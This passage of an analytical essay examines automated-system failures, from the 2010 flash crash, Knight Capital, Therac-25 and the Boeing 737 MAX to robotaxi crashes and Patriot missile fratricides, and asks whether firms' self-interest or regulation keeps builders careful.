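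Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes, and someone paid almost $100,000 for a share in Apple. Some of these trades used stub quotes, which are offers that dealers post at absurd prices without expecting anyone to accept them.

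### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the attention given to the fund company's program. It said the program made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. This weakens the case against the program, but perhaps less than it seems to, because much of the other selling came from middlemen who had just bought the same contracts. The program's share of sales by people who wanted to get out could have been much larger than 5%. CME Group also had an interest in defending its market. CME Group (2015) later said that regulators agreed the futures market had not caused the crash, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues read the joint report as placing the trigger there.

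In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao had engaged in spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash. Its sell orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. The program changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

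That doesn't prove that Sarao caused the crash. The program's orders disappeared at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined every order in the E-mini at one-millisecond intervals. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and say he could not have foreseen it. They think the nervous market and the fund company's large sale are enough to explain it, though they cannot rule out that other programs reacted to the spoofed orders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government find other cheats.

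Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders, who are also often blamed for the crash, did not change their pattern of buying and selling as prices fell. If they made the crash worse, they did it by following their usual rules in unusual conditions. Slower market makers did change their behavior.

Other researchers emphasize that the same investments trade in many places. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* describes research showing that prices in different markets had drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Traders had stopped closing these gaps by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* also finds that the fragmentation of trading across markets helps explain the extreme prices.

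Something besides the five-second pause may have contributed to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, were arriving later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders may have come back because they knew which prices to trust. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and say the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery. Given the timing, it is reasonable to think the pause helped, but one crash can't show that a five-second pause will usually stop a fall.

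### Who paid for the flash crash

The flash crash is an awkward test of whether self-interest makes firms careful, because several organizations' programs combined to cause it. The fund company's program followed its instructions, and a test on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong. The crash is close to Perrow's idea of an accident in a complex and tightly coupled system.

A limit on price or time would still have been an easy precaution. The joint report says the same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using manual orders and programs that factored in price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

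INSEAD Knowledge estimates that trading in disconnected markets cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The seller was a mutual fund company managing other people's savings, so its investors presumably bore most of this loss. Small investors elsewhere lost money when falling prices set off their automatic sell orders. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* mentions a worry that a shock to a few very active firms could spread to the whole market. A firm's own losses may therefore be much smaller than the damage its program helps to cause.

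### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital is a better test because the program belonged to the firm, the error happened inside it, and its owners took most of the loss. The firm also had plenty of experience, since its trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight accepted the SEC's order in the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying most of its findings.

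Knight's SMARS software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003.

Power Peg had once counted the shares bought or sold for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. Knight was no longer using Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would not stop when an order was complete.

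Knight's new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously turned on Power Peg. This was harmless as long as the old code was gone. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. Orders with the flag would activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

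On the morning of 1 August, the system received some customer orders for pre-market trading. From about 8:01, it sent staff 97 emails about SMARS that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30 with the old code still in place.

The eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them after they were complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Over 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders, resulting in 4 million trades covering 397 million shares.

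Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then began activating Power Peg on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The firm first put its loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

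### The controls that a rule already required

The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset financial limit for the whole firm and catch erroneous or duplicate orders. The rule was fully in force eight months before Knight's error.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, although the mismatch between 212 orders going in and millions coming out should have been easy to spot. The mistaken trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders, so the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

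Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading.

Other parts of Knight had safeguards that SMARS lacked. Some groups had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutoff but had not put one on SMARS, where a mistake could ruin the company.

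The SEC order does not describe anyone knowingly running a dangerous system. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, checked that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and believed it was true. The case is therefore consistent with the knowledge version of the restraint view. It fits the testing version much less well, because Knight skipped simple checks of a system with enormous authority.

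Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a group at the firm accidentally used test data to quote prices in real trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other programs could send mistaken orders in other ways.

### Why self-interest was not enough

Knight bore its own losses, so Carlsmith's point about companies that leave others to bear most of the harm doesn't apply to it. Suppose having a second technician check the servers would have cost $1,000 in staff time. The check would have been worth paying for if it removed even a 1 in 460,000 chance of losing $460 million, so a purely selfish firm that understood its position would have paid for it.

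Pressure to be ready on time may have played some part. The SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's program on 3 July, less than a month before it was due to start, and a broker that was not ready might have lost customers to one that was. But the SEC's order against Knight does not list the schedule as a cause, and the schedule can't explain why Knight left Power Peg untested for seven years. Knight's managers seem more likely to have been inattentive than to have gambled, because they could not weigh a risk that nobody had described to them.

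They had reason to look harder, because Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, had loudly criticized the Nasdaq exchange a few months earlier for mishandling Facebook's first day of trading (Yousuf 2012, *Dumbest Moments in Business*).

The market penalty for Knight was severe, and the later fine of $12 million was small by comparison. Knight's shares fell 32% on the day of the error and 63% the next, as The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reported. The SEC refused to let the firm reverse the trades, according to WatersTechnology's *KnightCo Looms, But First, Some History* (2012). Investors put in $400 million to keep Knight alive in exchange for stock convertible into 73% of the company, the Associated Press (2012) reported. Volume on a Knight trading system popular with high-speed traders fell 44% that month, according to Gandel's *Trading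 plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). In December, Knight agreed to merge with a rival, Getco.

Knight's losses were the kind of punishment that market forces are supposed to deliver, and they gave other brokers good reason to take notice. But Knight's owners had risked the same losses before August 2012, and that had not made the firm careful. The prospect of ruin makes a firm careful only if somebody there connects it to the server, the old code or the missing limit.

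### Price bands, halts and later shocks

Regulators imposed safeguards rather than relying on firms to add their own. In June 2010, within weeks of the flash crash, US exchanges began to halt trading in individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. In 2013 they started replacing these halts with price bands, which block trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Under these rules, Accenture's shares could not have fallen from $40 to a cent in three minutes. Exchanges also now halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, except in the last part of the session.

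CME Group had itself asked for some of this in its 2010 response, which urged regulators to require similar pauses and price limits in all the connected markets and to abolish stub quotes. An exchange that stops trading alone protects only its own prices, and its customers can trade elsewhere. The industry's self-interest favored caution here, but the industry needed a common rule to make that caution effective.

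Price bands alone would not have protected Knight, since prices moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved. Knight needed a limit on its own buying and selling. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market-access rule and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's notice to clients, advised other brokers to consider whether they had the same weaknesses and noted that the SEC was proposing wider rules on testing and maintaining important trading systems. The SEC adopted those rules in 2014, though they do not cover every broker.

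The new safeguards worked imperfectly on the morning of 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC report, says that the E-mini fell to its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and that trading in the E-mini stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. After the opening, price bands triggered more than 1,200 halts in about 470 shares and funds. The halts prevented trades at a penny but also made it harder to value funds that held halted shares. Stopping each share separately could therefore add to the confusion that halts are meant to reduce.

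In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, US exchanges halted the whole market on four days. The halts gave people time to think and place orders, but on 16 March the S&P 500 still closed 12% down. The safeguard had not failed, because investors were reacting to real bad news. A halt can interrupt a fall that feeds on itself, as in 2010, but it can't make shares worth more. The rules for US shares, including the new price bands, also did not apply to currency trading, where the pound fell suddenly in October 2016.

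### Short failures and lasting controls

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the limits on automated trading after 2010 as an example of a field learning from an early failure, and the later history mostly supports them. The limits have lasted more than a decade, partly because exchanges apply them automatically. The worst of the flash crash was over in minutes, and Knight's error did not bring down other large firms. These outcomes were much better than those of the welfare agencies, which kept raising false debts for years.

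The comparison in clock time is too favorable, however, because Knight came close to collapse in 45 minutes even with its own staff watching. The E-mini's automatic pause lasted five seconds and did not depend on anyone finding the cause. For systems this fast, the version of the restraint view that relies on correction depends on someone building and connecting stops before the failure.

The flash crash showed the whole industry what automated orders could do, and a rule then specified the limits brokers needed. Knight still lacked those limits in August 2012, while its staff certified that the firm complied. This is hard to explain if fear of loss alone is supposed to make firms restrain themselves. Trading better fits a more modest view, in which losses make firms willing to accept controls and regulators check that the controls work. But in Knight's case, the regulator checked after the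 money was gone.

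## Whether safety regulation holds builders back: radiotherapy machines, self-driving cars and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some regulators, unlike the SEC in Knight Capital's case, can act before a failure by keeping a product out of use until they are satisfied that it is safe. The restraint view should be strongest where regulators have this power, especially over physical products whose failures have visible victims.

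US rules on approval before use differ widely between aircraft, medical devices and cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies every new airliner design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines some medical devices thoroughly but lets many others onto the market because they resemble existing ones. No federal agency approves new car models. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards, and the states decide whether a car may drive itself on their roads.

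### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron treatment, magnets spread the beam. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times as much current at a target, and a filter then evened out and weakened the rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would spread or weaken it.

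An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that kept the beam off in this situation. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from an older machine's code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis did not cover programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

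On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it missed corrections made during most of that time. It therefore moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam settings for X-rays.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also wrongly indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed a key to proceed. The patient was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested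 a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 he was supposed to receive. He died five months later.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed a patient in Tyler, Texas. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started practicing on it. Nobody knew why until a physicist there heard about Tyler and traced the shutdowns to the unusual ways the students corrected their entries. The error had been only a nuisance because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

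### What the maker told hospitals and regulators

AECL had received its first hint nine months before Tyler. After a patient in Marietta, Georgia, was burned in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could produce an unspread electron beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later to say it could not. When a second patient was injured in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and told hospitals that the new one was at least 100,000 times safer.

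Partly because of this figure, staff in Yakima, Washington, were convinced that their machine could not have caused the striped burn a patient developed that December. AECL wrote to them in February 1986 that the Therac-25 could not have done it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL already knew about Hamilton. In March its engineers told the Tyler hospital much the same and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

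The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which required typing quickly. AECL's engineer failed to reproduce the error until Hager explained this.

In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault and to add an independent check on the turntable. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment after a fault, from five to three, and did not install the check. Some hospitals were more careful than AECL, including a clinic in Vancouver that had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

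The FDA did not examine the Therac-25 closely before hospitals began using it, and required only a notification showing that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is a poor test of a machine that does the same job as its predecessor but lacks the parts that made the older one safe. In May 1986 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective. It also rejected AECL's warning letter, which had told hospitals to disable the cursor key without explaining the danger.

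Even then, hospitals kept using the machine while the FDA and AECL negotiated over repairs. In January 1987 a second programming error caused an overdose in Yakima. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was above zero. The counter could not go past 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. According to an AECL manager, changes planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the accident. In February the US and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use.

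AECL seems to have trusted its own analysis more than the burned patients. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about AECL's management, so it is hard to say whether anyone at the company knew the denials were false. The case is much worse for the testing version of the restraint view, because AECL had removed proven safeguards and had no proper test plan for the software that replaced them.

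The rules are stricter now. A 1990 law requires hospitals as well as manufacturers to report serious incidents. Since 1997 the FDA has required makers of most such devices to control the design process and validate their software, and since February 2026 its quality rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485. A maker with one programmer and no test plan would have trouble meeting these rules. But makers still generally bring new radiotherapy accelerators to the US market by comparing them with an earlier device, and they supply most of the evidence themselves.

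### How MCAS gained power over the tail

The FAA examines a new airliner much more closely than the FDA examined the Therac-25. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the planes crashed within about two years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, blames both Boeing and the FAA.

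Boeing developed the MAX under heavy pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

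In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could tilt the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. It needed two signals, a steep angle and a high g-force (the load that passengers feel in a tight turn). Test flights in 2016 revealed handling problems at low speed too, so Boeing let MCAS act at low speed and tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Slow flight does not produce high g-forces, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. This left a single angle sensor in control of a movement four times as large. MCAS could also act again seconds after the pilots had countered it. Because the stabilizer could tilt less than 5 degrees in the direction MCAS moved it, two uncorrected movements could take it to its limit.

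The plane carried two angle sensors, and comparing them would have exposed a faulty one. A version of MCAS that Boeing built for a military tanker already used two. On the MAX, Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct a false activation. Federal guidelines allow four seconds for this. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or the airlines, and the rules did not require it to.

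Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to an internal email from June 2013, Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an older function, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training still thought that MCAS worked only at high speed.

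### Two crashes in less than five months

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that switching off the power to the stabilizer would stop it, and the plane landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

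The FAA responded by reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabilizer. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, in effect accepting the risk of another crash before the fix was ready. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew did use the switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer back by hand. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

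The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. This was quick compared with the earlier cases. But the first crash was about as clear a warning as a regulator gets, and the people who could have stopped the flights after it had a written estimate of the danger and let them continue. This is strong evidence against the knowledge version of the restraint view, although the FAA could reasonably hope that pilots who knew about the problem would cope with it.

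### What the crashes cost Boeing

The MAX did not carry US passengers again until the end of 2020, and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

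The Justice Department reopened its criminal case against Boeing in 2024 after deciding that the company had broken the agreement. The case ended in November 2025. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed it at the government's request, despite disagreeing with the decision to drop it.

The families' lawsuits continued into 2026. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) describes a widow hearing Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time. A federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

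Investors have had less success. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let shareholders sue as a group over the alleged concealment of the MAX's problems. Boeing also won the dismissal of a suit that sought to hold its directors and officers responsible for the failures behind a 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a MAX in flight (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

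Boeing would have saved money by connecting the second sensor. But, as at Knight Capital, the people responsible did not think they were risking an enormous loss, which was much harder to see than the discount promised to Southwest.

### Uber's switched-off brakes

Not every developer of self-driving cars expanded as cautiously as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests.

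In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for testing permits. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them and had very few rules. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but Uber had set that system to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also programmed its software to wait one second before responding to a sudden danger,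 so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently.

This left only the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one a few months earlier. Each decision made some sense alone, because two braking systems can interfere with each other and a car that keeps braking for no reason is also dangerous. Together, they made one bored person the only safeguard against a known weakness in the software. Arizona suspended Uber's testing about a week after the crash, and Uber sold the self-driving business at the end of 2020.

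### Cruise's missing detail

In August 2023 California let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, sell driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to the public and federal regulators. Its staff tried to play the full video at meetings with officials, but the connection was poor and they did not mention what it showed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, after spending more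 than $10 billion.

### Waymo's record and Tesla's position

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in a Phoenix suburb in 2020 and later entered other cities. Waymo (2026) says that its software goes through a formal safety review before driving on public roads. The company has published its criteria for this review. By September 2026 its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver.

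Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95% reduction corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58.

A company has an interest in figures like these, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% lower for Waymo, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

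The advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). They have also driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Drivers in the United States have slightly more than one fatality per 100 million miles, which would mean about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

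Waymo has not always been cautious. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, and according to CBT News, the company has kept entering new cities despite repeated recalls and federal scrutiny.

Tesla took a different route by selling driver-assistance software to the public and asking owners to supervise it. In 2023 it recalled about two million cars because the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and in 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal crash. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October 2026, Archer still described Tesla as a company that would soon join Waymo (*Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*). The IIHS results don't apply to Tesla, because the abstract of the study, *Rise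 of the machines*, limits them to the driverless vehicles the researchers examined.

### Did the safer companies win because they were safer?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the more careful self-driving companies have done better. Waymo is still growing, while Uber and Cruise gave up after notorious crashes, so the pattern is real. But three companies are a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. Waymo had an early start and a parent, Alphabet, that could afford to lose money for more than a decade. Uber sold its self-driving unit during a pandemic that had badly damaged its main business. General Motors, which owned Cruise, cited the time and money that robotaxis would need and the growing competition. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, was cautious and had no comparable scandal, but it still closed in 2022.

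Tesla is even stronger evidence against the claim that the market mainly rewards caution. It has let customers use its driving software on almost any road and has paid for some of the resulting harm through lawsuits, yet it was still the world's most valuable carmaker at the end of 2025.

Cruise's failure is the best evidence that a careless company loses its business, but the market wasn't solely responsible. Cruise lost its California permits first, and passengers could not have punished it for the worst part of the accident, which they had not heard about. One crash threatened the company's survival because a regulator could withdraw its permission to operate. Uber had avoided that power by taking its cars to another state.

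### Where regulators depended on the builder

Regulation did hold some systems back. The FDA forced AECL to rebuild a radiotherapy machine that AECL had called safe, and the FAA let the MAX return only after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act once instead of repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called it extraordinary, given recent advances in aviation safety, that two new planes of the same model crashed so soon after each other. Regulators have presumably stopped other dangerous designs that never became famous.

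Approval before use failed when the regulator relied mainly on the builder's description of the system. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, which is partly unavoidable because an agency can't employ enough engineers to repeat all of a manufacturer's work. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the problems that later caused both crashes. The employee did not report the concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

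FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA employees who responded expected that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX complied with the rules. If so, a builder could comply without its regulator understanding the plane's most dangerous behavior.

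After the second Yakima accident, an FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the Therac-25's software might fail. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware that would keep the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position, whatever the software did. This made the agency less dependent on the builder, because a regulator can check a physical limit like this without trusting the builder's account of thousands of lines of code.

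No equally simple interlock exists for a car in traffic, so regulators have to rely more on crash records. The companies also supply these, and in 2025 Tesla asked the federal government to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential. IIHS researchers had to read and classify such descriptions one by one to compare Waymo with human drivers, and they warn that this method will not be sustainable as the number of driverless cars grows.

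## Whether a human approver is a safeguard: Patriot missiles and AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces usually answer concerns about automated weapons by saying that a person makes the final decision. Uber's self-driving car also had a person supervising it, but that safety driver was looking at a phone. A reviewer limits harm only by recognizing a wrong output and rejecting it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument excludes military AI, but the military's experience is still relevant because organizations of every kind rely on human review, and armies have tried it under some of the hardest conditions.

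### How a Patriot battery identified its targets

The Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who worked on the system over more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

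Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft. The Army introduced it in 1984 with instructions not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step, so crews switched the mode on against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Because it appeared to succeed, the Army came to rely on it.

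The computer classified an object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The battery sends this coded radio question, and a device on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. One category was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals, so a crew that saw this label had reason to think the missile was coming for them.

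### Two allied aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet began descending toward its base in Kuwait. Its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The plane did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

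The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighboring unit and could not see the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

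US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew made the decision to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the system that had misidentified it.

After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had units leave the Patriot in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one fired at once. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

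As the correction version of the restraint view predicts, the commanders had added a human safeguard within days of a failure. But with the new step in place, an ordinary order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unjustified because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

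### What the Army taught its crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Department, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

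US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, as Hawley (2007) notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and two of those engagements were mistakes. That is 18% of engagements, but only about one mistake per 20,000 flights, out of 41,000 flights in total. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a very low error rate per aircraft meant that a large share of the apparent missiles were false alarms. A crew that knew only the rate per flight would have had little reason to question an alert.

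The Army taught crews to trust the system anyway. Hawley quotes a description of its culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training was mostly rote drills, which prepared crews to carry out an engagement but not to notice when one was a mistake. The Army had also reduced training and crew experience after 1991. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

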